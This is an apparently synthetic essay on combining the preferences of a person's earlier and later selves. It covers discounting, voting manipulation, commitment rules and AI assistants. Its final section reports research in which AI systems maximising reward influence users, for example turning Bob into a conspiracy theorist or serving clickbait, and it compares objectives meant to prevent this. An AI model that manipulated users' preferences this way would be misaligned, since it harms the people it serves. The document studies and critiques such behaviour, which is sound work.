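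Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the experiment's results are evidence only against stationarity, not time consistency, because participants made only one-off choices between complete streams. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to let participants choose a plan, give the group its first-period outcome, and then ask participants to choose again among the ways of continuing.

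### Keeping the weights from the first date

Millner and Heal make a similar objection to the theorem. They separate three properties that people often confuse:

- Stationarity concerns one date. Postponing two streams by the same delay doesn't change how someone ranks them today.
- Time invariance compares dates. A person ranks the futures ahead of them in the same way whether it is this year or next.
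- Time consistency concerns plans. A plan that is best today will still be best when its later steps fall due.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group without a dictator can't have stationary preferences if its members' discount factors differ, but it can still carry out its plans if it gives up time invariance.

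To do this, it must keep using the evaluation it made at the first date. In practice, each member's weight shrinks in every period in proportion to that member's own discount factor. If member i starts with the weight wᵢ, then after τ periods the weight is

wᵢδᵢ^τ / (w₁δ₁^τ + w₂δ₂^τ + …).

Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, which then change as follows.

| Periods since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
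|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine's weight | 50% | 38% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Patience's weight | 50% | 62% | 72% | 80% | 91% | 99% |

At the start, the two selves planned to pass up 10 units in period 1 for 15 in period 2. When period 1 comes, the 15 units would be worth an average of 9.75 under equal weights, less than the 10 available immediately, so the selves would abandon the plan. Under the new weights, the 15 units are worth about 10.27, so they keep to the plan.

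Patience soon makes nearly all the decisions, which looks unfair to Constantine. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about 60-year-old twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune that a planner divides equally between them. Ada spends most of her share in ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then goes back to equal weights and ignores the past, she will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share of the enjoyment. On this view, Constantine's falling weight is fair because the original plan already gave the early years the emphasis he wanted.

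Millner and Heal show that the shrinking weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's lifetime benefits, including past ones. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. A model in which all members of a household share one discount factor fitted the data badly, while a model with shifting weights fitted much better. Millner and Heal take this as evidence that households take the past into account.

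The defence is less convincing for successive selves. Ada and Bertha are both present throughout, as two lasting motives within a person might be. Millner and Heal contrast them with a nation that discovers oil, where each generation must decide how much to extract. Those alive at the time will probably weigh only their own views, however carefully earlier generations planned. Millner and Heal therefore find time invariance more realistic when the decision-makers change, though they don't claim that it is fair. A person whose values change a great deal seems more like the oil nation than like Ada and Bertha.

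Someone must also choose the first date. For the twins, it is the day they inherit, but a life has no such obvious starting point. If a woman gives her impatient and patient sides equal weight at 20, and each period is a year, her impatient side will have only 1% of the weight by the time she is 30. If she starts the calculation at 30 instead, her impatient side will have half the weight at that age.

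Hayashi and colleagues describe a further objection from an earlier paper by Hayashi, that a planner's past choice of a plan isn't enough to justify following it now. If a moral reason supported equal weights at the first date, it should also support them at the next. This resembles Hedden's view that Alice's January plan doesn't bind her merely because she made it. A reply like the one about the twins works only if the past enjoyment is itself a reason to change the weights.

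### Asking for less than unanimity among today's members

Another way to avoid a dictator is to keep the constant discount factor and weaken the unanimity condition. The usual condition requires the planner to follow the current generation whenever all its members agree, even if later generations would object. Feng and Ke argue that this takes too few people into account, and they require the planner to follow an agreement only if it includes every individual in every generation.

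In Feng and Ke's model, each individual lives for one period, ignores the past and cares about the future. Hayashi and colleagues interpret the condition as treating one person's successive selves as separate individuals, which makes this model a better fit for a single life than Jackson and Yariv's. For example, Constantine and Patience both want the package of 41, −130 and 100 in the first period. By the second period, the gain of 41 is in the past, and the rest is worth −80 to Constantine and −50 to Patience. Their second-period selves therefore object, so the planner is free to refuse the package.

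Feng and Ke find that a planner who gives every self some weight must usually be more patient than any of them. The simplest case is one person whose discount factor is always 0.5. The table shows how three of this person's selves value a unit of benefit in each of the first three periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Weight given to this self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
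| Second self | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Third self | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | |

The weighted sum has a constant discount factor of 0.8, although every self has a discount factor of 0.5. Including later selves makes the planner more patient because they value later periods more than earlier selves do. If the planner used 0.5, every self after the first would have to have zero weight, so the first self would be a dictator. With a factor below 0.5, the second self would need a negative weight.

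When people differ in patience but all have the same tastes, it is enough for the planner to be more patient than the least patient person. If their tastes are sufficiently different and the time horizon is long enough, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person. The planner for Constantine and Patience would then need a discount factor above 0.8.

This result gives a person a reason to save more than they feel like saving at any time. But each self would think the plan required too much patience and would rather spend more now. Since only the present self can act, the plan would probably need some form of commitment. Hayashi and colleagues note that economists interpret the planner's extra patience as a kind of paternalism. The main version of the model assumes that a person's discounting doesn't change, so it covers selves who live at different times but not selves who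 become more or less patient with age.

*Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency* (Billot and Qu, 2022) weakens unanimity for a different reason. In its example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy the baby, but she is patient and worries about the child's future. Bob would enjoy family life later, but he is impatient and would hate looking after a baby. They agree not to have a child, but for opposite reasons, much like the people in Mongin's example who all want a bridge.

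Ana scores the first period with a child at 1.96 and the second at −2. Her discount factor is 0.99, so her total is −0.02. Bob scores the same periods at −1.9 and 18, but his discount factor is 0.1, so his total is −0.1. If the two count equally, their average scores are 0.03 for the first period and 8 for the second. Both averages are positive, so a household with these average tastes would want a child whatever its discount factor.

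Billot and Qu propose that an agreement should count only if it still holds when we pair each person's tastes with every person's discount factor. If Ana had Bob's discount factor, her total would be 1.76 and she would want the child, so the couple's agreement doesn't count. Under this condition, the household can average tastes and discounting separately without a dictator, but it is still more patient about the distant future than the near future.

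To get a constant discount factor as well, they apply the condition only to streams that differ in just two periods. Billot and Qu (2025), in *Stationary altruism and time consistency*, report that in their model this is the only way for the group to stay consistent without a dictator, and that the group's discount factor is then a weighted average of its members'. Constantine and Patience could therefore use 0.65. As a pair they would still reject the package of 41, −130 and 100, but the weaker condition doesn't require them to accept it, because the package covers three periods.

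It is hard to see why agreement between two motives in one person should count over two periods but not over three. Billot and Qu mention economists who limit people's altruism to the next generation. That may be reasonable for parents and children, but it doesn't obviously justify ignoring a package that both motives favour. Hayashi and colleagues attribute a more modest result to Hayashi and Lombardi. It also weakens unanimity and still requires the group to adopt exactly one member's discount factor, but it gives a fair way of choosing which, based on a generalised median.

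### Artificial agents with several objectives

The same problem affects artificial agents that pursue several objectives. Designers usually give such an agent a "Markovian" reward function, which ignores what happened before. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that agents with several objectives generally need rewards that also depend on the past.

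In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play each day. Play brings a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 for future play. Work brings 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

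The theorem assumes that the preferences for each objective, and those of the agent as a whole, rank uncertain prospects by expected value and don't lead to reversed plans. It also assumes that if two prospects are equally good on every objective, the agent is indifferent between them. This is weaker than Jackson and Yariv's unanimity condition, since it doesn't require the agent to follow a shared preference. Pitis shows that no Markovian way of combining the objectives meets these requirements for every set of discount factors. The problem disappears if all the objectives have the same discount factor.

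Pitis solves this by letting the agent's rewards depend on its history. In each period, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor, so it has to remember only one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9. Another day of play would now add 0.25 but lose 0.27 by delaying work, so the agent starts working. Millner and Heal use the same shrinking weights to keep a group consistent.

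Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted rewards to depend on history in order to represent commitments such as Alice's limit on fast food. In Pitis's example, by contrast, the need for memory comes only from combining two objectives with different discount factors, since neither objective refers to the past.

Consistency also has the drawback that the agent's preferences in the first period govern everything that follows. Pitis thinks people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. In each period, the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with new ones, and the old weights get a share η between 0 and 1. The agent always keeps to its first plan if η is 1 and starts afresh each period if η is 0.

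Pitis tries this on an agent whose preferences gradually change over the first ten days, until it values play only as an occasional break.

| η | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
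| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the agent still adopts the new pattern eventually, and the result is almost as good as the original plan by the first day's preferences. This is because those preferences give very little weight to the distant future, when the agent departs from the plan. The approach would work less well for someone whose early self cared deeply about the distant future, such as Fernando with his pension pledge.

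Historical discounting gives up strict time consistency, though only slightly when η is close to 1. A designer using it in an assistant would have to decide how quickly a user's earlier wishes should lose influence, and Pitis's axioms don't determine the answer. The 0.98 agent takes 50 days of uninterrupted work to act on a change in preferences that was complete after ten days.

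## Misreporting by the self who speaks to the assistant, from 2006

All the methods described so far assume that each self's preferences are known. An assistant has only what its user types, what it has stored from earlier conversations, and what it can infer from both. If Alice knows that her assistant weighs tonight's wishes against January's, she has a reason to exaggerate tonight's.

### When a false vote pays

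Voting theorists call a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Alice's January, June and December selves each vote for a meal plan, the plan with the most votes wins, and January's choice wins any tie. January's favourite is salads, June's is burgers and December's is soups, so salads win on the tie-break if all three vote honestly. June likes salads least. If June votes for soups instead, soups win by two votes to one, which June prefers to salads.

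Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that nearly every voting system has this weakness, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the result for rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options, whatever rankings the voters hold. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

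1. One fixed voter's favourite always wins.
2. Some option never wins, however everyone votes.
3. Some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting.

Few people would accept either of the first two, which leaves the third. The theorem doesn't apply to majority rule between two options, because a voter who lies can only help the option they like less.

Asking for numerical scores instead of rankings doesn't prevent misreporting, because voters can easily exaggerate how strongly they feel. Gibbard derived his result from a more general theorem about games, which covers any kind of ballot as long as chance plays no part. In the second of Pettigrew's two groups of voters, option b had the higher average because one voter cared so much. But if scores can run from 0 to 10, the first voter, who scored a at 5 and b at 4, can report 10 and 0 instead, which raises a's average to 5.7 and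 lowers b's to 4.7.

### A false ranking of careers

Pettigrew argues that tactical voting can't arise among a person's selves, because his method combines their true orderings and not the ones they report. His argument is reasonable for someone deciding alone, who has nobody else to mislead, but it doesn't hold when an assistant combines the orderings.

His example of a choice among five careers, which he used against Arrow's independence condition, shows what could go wrong. In the case where librarian narrowly won under the Borda count, the present self and the two equally likely future selves ranked the careers as follows:

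| Points | Present self | Future self 1 | Future self 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | police officer | librarian | librarian |
| 4 | librarian | police officer | ranger |
| 3 | carpenter | actor | police officer |
| 2 | actor | carpenter | carpenter |
| 1 | ranger | ranger | actor |

In either future, the present self and the future self each have half the vote. Averaging over the two futures therefore gives the present ranking a weight of one half and each future ranking a quarter. Librarian scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.5, and police officer scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25.

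The present self would rather be a police officer, and it has several ways of getting that result.

| What the present self reports | Police officer | Librarian |
|---|---|---|
| the truth | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| its own ranking, with librarian moved to last place | 4.25 | 3 |
| its own ranking, with librarian and carpenter swapped | 4.25 | 4 |
| its own true ranking, but with future self 1 preferring police work to the library | 4.5 | 4.25 |

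In Pettigrew's version, the present self moves librarian to the bottom of its ranking. Swapping two careers is enough, and an assistant would find that much harder to spot. The present self can also tell the truth about what it wants now and misreport what it will want later, which works just as well.

Working out a false ballot is easy here, though some voting theorists hope it will be too hard for voters to misreport. With five careers, there are only 120 rankings to try. Conitzer and Walsh also describe a quick method for rules like the Borda count. The voter puts the desired winner first, then fills each lower place with any option that still lets the desired winner win.

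### Changing a preference on purpose

Pettigrew allows that a self could sway the result honestly by changing what it wants. If the present self came to dislike the life of a librarian "actively and vigorously", its true ranking would put librarian last, and police officer would win. He calls this preference-management. He doubts that people can do it and doesn't think the possibility is a strong objection to the Borda count.

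Another of his examples suggests that people can slowly change their own preferences. His character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He expects his preferences to move towards those of his friend Gail if he spends more time with her. Someone who wanted to like libraries less could presumably seek out friends who find them dull.

Whether this wrongs the future selves is less clear. They develop out of the present self, so the new distaste would probably last, and they might not want to be librarians either. If it faded, they would have lost a career they wanted to a passing dislike that someone had cultivated for that purpose. An assistant would find this harder to deal with than a lie, because the user's report would be true. (An assistant may also change its user's preferences itself, which is a separate problem.)

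### Who can falsify what

The present self fills in its own ballot, as a citizen does in an election, but it also has a good deal of influence over the ballots of the person's other selves.

Past ballots are the hardest to change. Alice can't reword the message she sent in January, but she can tell the assistant that she wasn't serious, that her doctor has since changed the advice, or that she never meant the instruction to cover birthdays, and her January self can't reply. If the assistant lets users delete its memories, she can also remove the message.

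The assistant has to forecast future selves' ballots, largely from what the present self says and does in front of it. The user choosing a career could mention a dislike of quiet rooms, or ask enthusiastic questions about police work for a month, and neither would look like an attempt to influence a vote.

Earlier selves could misreport too, because every self is the present one at some point. In January, Alice could have overstated her illness, or described any later appetite for burgers as weakness so that the assistant would discount it. Her report then became part of the record. Conitzer and Walsh list lost information among the drawbacks of manipulation, since after an election with many tactical votes, nobody knows how popular the losing options really were. They also point out that tactical voting puts less informed voters at a disadvantage. Over a life, the selves who understand how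 the assistant weighs their wishes would gain an advantage over those who did not know it was weighing them.

People can also mislead an assistant without meaning to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI system's answers, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities were. Written feedback was more informative, in that length counted for less in the ratings of people who had at some point asked for briefer replies. This suggests that an assistant can learn more from a specific request, such as January's instruction to refuse fast food, than from a general statement that health matters a great deal.

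Relying on behaviour instead of words can also mislead, because people often spend time on things they wish they wouldn't. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with a deliberate side, which decides whether to start on something, and an impulsive side, which decides how long to continue. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer who distracts her. Suppose she always accepts calm music and listens for 10 minutes, but listens for 30 minutes when she accepts the singer's songs. A service that maximises listening time will stop offering the singer only if she accepts those songs less than a third of the time.

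With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that a user who looks ahead beyond a critical horizon can teach the algorithm what she wants, while a more short-sighted user ends up serving the algorithm's goal. Adding a signal that takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit, such as a button to click, makes this horizon much shorter.

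The woman acts strategically to correct a misleading record, and an assistant that treated every strategic act as deception would penalise her for doing so. Shirali takes the deliberate side's interests to be the user's true ones and holds them fixed for the session, so the model gives no way to decide whom to believe when the January and June selves both deliberate and still disagree.

How much people reveal may also depend on the assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people seek advice from language models every day for five days. Some models used earlier conversations, some used a survey participants had filled in beforehand, and some were not personalised. Most of the changes over the five days came from repeated use, but people with personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information, and in their attitudes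 to both.

None of these studies covers deliberate deception. There seems to be little research so far on people who misreport to their own assistant to win an argument with an earlier or later self, so it is unclear how common this is, or whether ordinary users know enough about how assistants weigh evidence to try it.

### Medians and fixed ballots

One remedy is to restrict the rule to choices where a self has no reason to misreport. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considers options on a line and voters with single-peaked preferences, who like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. If each voter reports only a favourite, choosing the median is strategy-proof. As in the vote on working hours, a self gains nothing by exaggerating its ideal, and if it reports a favourite on the other side of the median, it can only move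 the result away from that ideal.

Moulin shows that if a rule is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike and never picks an option when another would suit some voter better and none worse, it must choose the median of the voters' favourites, possibly after adding some fixed ballots. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters.

The records that past selves leave behind could serve as Moulin's fixed ballots, although his belong to no voter. Suppose two past selves favoured 30 and 50 hours. If the present self reports a number between these, that number is the median and is chosen. If it reports 60, the median is 50. The past selves have in effect set a lower and an upper limit, and the present self can choose freely between them, with no reason to lie. But if only the present self counts as a voter, Moulin's conditions allow no fixed ballots and the present self decides everything, so the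 limits are justified only if past selves still have a claim to be heard.

The median rule protects much less against misreporting when the present self also shapes the forecasts. Suppose a past self wanted 40 hours, the present self wants 60, and the assistant would forecast 30 for a future self if it had accurate information. The median is 40. If the present self persuades the assistant that the future self will want 60, the median becomes 60. The rule removes the incentive to misreport one's own preference, but here one self controls two of the three ballots. An assistant could instead base its forecast on what similar people wanted later in life, which the user can't influence. This would make the forecast harder to manipulate, but it might fit this user badly.

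The rule also needs options that lie on a line, and careers generally don't. Conitzer and Walsh warn against rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked, since that would force honest voters to misreport.

Using chance is another way to prevent misreporting, but not a very attractive one. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategy-proof rule involving chance amounts to a lottery over rules in which only one voter matters or only two options can win. For example, a person could pick an age at random and let the self of that age choose the career. No self would gain by misreporting its ranking, but the choice would ignore all the other selves.

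Research on training AI systems with feedback from several people has reached similar results. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study systems that learn from people's comparisons between possible outputs. They cite an earlier finding that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count, the rule that the present self exploited in the careers example. In the worst case, a single strategic person can make one of the newer methods perform almost arbitrarily badly by overstating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

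Strategy-proof methods can also produce poor outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k people, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. This is because, as Gibbard showed, a strategy-proof method must either follow one person or choose between two fixed options. With three selves, it would guarantee no more than a third of what an honest vote could achieve.

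Their remedy is to estimate how much each person values each feature and use the median for every feature, with some allowance for error. This is approximately strategy-proof if the designers can adjust the features independently and have enough varied data from each person. Future selves have supplied no data, so the method can't protect them in the same way.

### Leaving room for real needs

Alice in January might not want to ban fast food outright, because on some evenings she could be ill or have worked a double shift, and she would want the assistant to make an exception. But only Alice that evening will know how bad things are, and she will be tempted to exaggerate. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this problem for someone deciding how much to save.

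In their model, a planner sets the rules in advance and a spender, who is the same person later on, divides a budget y between spending now (c) and saving for later (k). The spender's need θ averages 1, and a higher θ makes current spending more valuable. Only the spender observes it. The two selves evaluate the result differently:

- The planner values it at θU(c) + W(k), averaged over the possible needs.
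- The spender values it at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1.

U and W are the satisfaction from spending now and later, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend now. The planner and the spender agree that a greater need, θ, justifies more spending. If an outsider could verify θ, the planner could specify the right amount for each level of need. Without verification, temptation can look like need, because a spender with need θ makes the same choices as the planner would with the larger need θ/β. If β is 0.8, an ordinary need of 1 looks like a pressing need of 1.25.

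The planner can respond by limiting the options, so that nobody has to judge the spender's claims. For example, if the budget is 100, satisfaction is logarithmic, β is 0.8, and all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, the best rule requires the spender to save at least 44.

| Need | Spending the planner would want | Spending if free to choose | Spending under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
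| 0.5 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 1.25 | 56 | 61 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 65 | 56 |

No need is great enough for the planner to want more than 60 spent, so the rule can block such spending at no loss. The limit is lower, at 56, because the planner can't tell a need of 1.4 from a smaller one combined with temptation. The planner would want 56 spent for a need of 1.25, the average among the spenders the limit restricts. A spender with the greatest need therefore gets less than the 60 the planner would want, and one with a small need still overspends. If temptation were stronger, with β at 0.5, the planner would limit spending to 50. Every spender would then spend exactly that much, so the rule would leave no flexibility.

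Amador and colleagues also show when a minimum-savings rule is the best possible restriction. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and let f(θ) be its density. The rule is best if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the level of need at which the minimum starts to restrict the spender. In the example, this expression is 1.2θ − 0.5, which always rises. With β at 0.8, the condition fails only if the density drops very steeply, by more than about 6% for each 1% increase in need.

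Where it does drop that steeply, the planner can do better by also forbidding a band of intermediate amounts. Spenders who would have chosen an amount in the band must move to its lower or upper edge. Most of them have needs near the bottom of the band, so more move down than up, and the planner gains more from those who spend less than it loses from those who spend more.

A person can enforce a minimum-savings rule by locking part of their money in an account that pays out only later. A different arrangement allows extra spending only if the person throws some money away, which makes exaggeration expensive. Amador and colleagues had argued that this is never needed when there are only two possible levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that this was wrong: the best arrangement can include such waste with two levels, and can impose it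 on those with the greatest need even when needs vary continuously. Shirali's button similarly lets users show how strongly they feel by giving something up.

Needs often last, so a claim made this month affects how believable the same claim is next month. Halac and Yared extend the approach to lasting needs, with a government in place of the individual. An assistant would face this problem whenever a user reported something like a long illness.

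The analysis finds the restriction that is best by the standards of the planner, the earlier self, and treats the later self's greater impatience as temptation. This suits someone who expects to be tempted and wants help, but not Blandine, whose later values were no lapse. A rule designed by her musical self would only have delayed her move to physics. An assistant trying to be fair to both selves would also have to take the planner's word for how weak the later self will be, and a planner who wanted more control could exaggerate that too.

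For Alice, the equivalent of a minimum-savings rule would be an allowance of, say, two fast-food orders a month that she didn't have to justify. She would have no reason to invent a terrible day for the first two, and inventing one would not get her a third. The drawback is that she would still get only two orders in a month with three terrible days.

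## When the choice decides which future selves exist, from 2019

Roughly the same future selves will live with Alice's rule whether she allows herself two fast-food orders a month or three. Other choices change who her future selves are. Voting theory starts from a fixed list of voters, so it gives no guidance when the result of the vote determines who the voters will be.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. Her present self is against it. If she has one, each of her four future selves will be glad she did. If she doesn't, four different selves will live through the same years, and each will be glad she stayed childless.

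| If she | Present self votes for | Four future selves vote for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a child | childlessness | parenthood | parenthood wins 4 to 1 |
| stays childless | childlessness | childlessness | childlessness wins 5 to 0 |

Her electorate is choice-dependent, meaning that her choice affects which future selves exist or what they prefer. Whichever of the two options she chooses, most of the resulting selves favor it, so a rule of doing what most of her selves want permits both.

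Comparing the margins always favors the option she already prefers, because her future selves approve of whatever happened and her present self votes in both electorates. Here she would pick childlessness, since 5 to 0 is wider than 4 to 1. Pooling all nine possible selves also favors her present preference, because the eight future selves split evenly and her present self breaks the tie.

In other cases, whichever option a person chooses, her future self will wish she had chosen differently. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel could meet, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had.

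The approval of future selves can also be a poor guide. Another of his characters, Deborah, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. She wants to wait, but if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she wouldn't prefer to have had a different one. Her later selves would then endorse a decision that seems plainly wrong now.

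The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone can make such decisions rationally. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her argument, making the decision changes the values a person would use to judge it. Pettigrew, whose dilemma about adoption has the same form, thinks a rational choice is still possible.

### Scoring each option by the selves it creates

Pettigrew builds the changes of value into his description of what might happen. Each possible state of the world specifies what the person values at every time, along with everything else that matters. To evaluate an option, the person takes each state that might follow from it and averages the scores that the selves in that state give it. They then average over the states, using the probabilities they would assign if they chose that option:

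V(a) = Σₛ P(s, if a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + …]

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are the scores from the selves who exist in state s, and the α's are their weights.

Suppose the woman's selves would give these scores on a common scale.

| | Score for parenthood | Score for childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 20 | 60 |
| Each future self if she has a child | 80 | 30 |
| Each future self if she doesn't | 20 | 60 |

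If all five selves in each life count equally, parenthood scores (20 + 4 × 80) / 5 = 68 and childlessness scores 60, so she should have the child. If her present self gets more than a third of the weight, she should not.

She may also be unsure how parenthood would change her. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would never take to it, and that her four future selves would then score it at 10. That life would average 12, so parenthood's expected score falls to 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 12 = 51.2, which is lower than the score for childlessness. With equal weights, she would need to be at least 86% sure of taking to parenthood for it to score higher.

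This method gives one answer where counting votes gave two, but it never uses the 30 in the table. The result depends only on how well each life suits the selves who would live it, not on how they would have scored the other life. If every score from the parent selves were 15 points lower, they would still prefer parenthood by 50 points, but its average would drop to 56 and childlessness would win. This is why Aneri, choosing between two careers, needed a common zero for her earlier and later scales.

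It can also favour becoming someone who is easier to please. Pettigrew makes this criticism of a rival theory that ignores present values, objecting that it "will always exhort me to change my utilities" if this would get him more of what he would then want. Giving weight to the present self makes such changes less attractive, but a large enough rise in the later scores can still outweigh the present self's values.

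### Adding and removing voters

Computer scientists study a similar problem in ordinary elections. In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is for an election's chair to control the result. Their chair knows how everyone will vote and can change who votes, which candidates stand or how the election is divided into parts. In one version, the chair may add a limited number of voters from a pool, and in another may remove a limited number.

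When the option with the most votes wins, the chair can simply add supporters of the preferred option until it is ahead. The woman needs only two parent selves to outvote her present self, and having a child adds four. It also removes the four childless selves who would have voted the other way.

Strategy-proof rules remove the incentive to lie, but they don't prevent a person from changing the result by creating new selves who vote honestly. For example, taking the median of the selves' preferred working hours is strategy-proof, yet creating two more selves who honestly want 60 hours can raise the median.

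An election chair who turns voters away excludes people who already exist and can complain, unlike selves who never come into existence. The woman's present self is also unlikely to rig the vote, because she doesn't want a child and has no reason to create future selves who are parents. Control is a more serious worry when someone else can influence what she will want.

### When an AI system changes the voter

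Carroll and colleagues model an AI system with this power. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step. In the standard version, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward according to one fixed function. In theirs, the agent's actions can also change the person's reward function. If the world is in state s and the person's cognitive state is θ, action a leads to a new pair, s′ and θ′, with probability

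T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, even one taken when the person is in a different state. So people can have views about what the AI should do after it has changed them.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook.

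| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while altered Bob wants the AI always to show it. No policy is best by both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Original Bob scores the first step, so showing him conspiracy theories lowers the sum by 100. Altered Bob scores every later step, and each adds 100.

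| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Always show them | −100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

If the AI plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Pettigrew's method lets each self score the whole course of events. Over ten steps, original Bob scores constant influence at −1,000, altered Bob scores it at 1,000, and inaction scores 100. If the self at each step counts equally, original Bob gets 10% of the weight and influence wins. He would need more than 45% for inaction to win.

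Original Bob's −100 may be too mild. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first step below −800, which would protect him for ten steps. But altered Bob could then raise his own score to 200 per step, and influence would win again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between selves and point out that the contest never settles.

They also prove a more general result for cases with finitely many states, no chance events and two possible reward functions, where a particular action switches the person permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the AI could earn a higher average reward per step after the switch, scored by the second function, than the best average it could earn without the switch, scored by the first. Then, for any long enough planning horizon, every policy that maximises the moment-by-moment total changes the person.

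The proof works because the cost of making the switch is fixed while the benefit keeps growing. An advantage of only 1 point per step will eventually outweigh a cost of 1,000. (Bob can recover, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Shortening the AI's planning horizon would protect Bob, but not everyone. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommendation system that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first but leaves users disillusioned, which lowers their later scores. The system chooses clickbait unless it looks more than one step ahead. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make its users addicted.

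Maximising the moment-by-moment total can even override a unanimous preference. In another of their examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the altered person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The altered person scores both options 20 points higher, so the AI raises the total by creating that person, although neither version wants it to. A similar shift reversed the parenthood decision when the parent selves' scores all fell by 15.

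### Eight ways to count the selves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI. The table applies each to Bob, over at least three steps, and to Derek, a character they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing that ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

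| Objective | Whose values count | Influences Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each moment's self scores that moment | yes | no | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the last self scores everything | yes | yes | ignores how the last self came about |
| Initial reward | the first self scores everything | no | yes | can lock in early values or make later selves miserable |
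| Natural shifts reward | the selves who would have arisen without the AI | no | yes | gives up on improving a person's values and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | each moment's self, but the AI must not change which selves arise | no | no | often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | the current self scores the next step only | no | yes | overlooks later costs and limits what the AI can do |
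| Privileged reward | one self that the designer selects | depends on the self | depends on the self | someone must decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | every reachable self, each with a veto | no | no | often allows only inaction |

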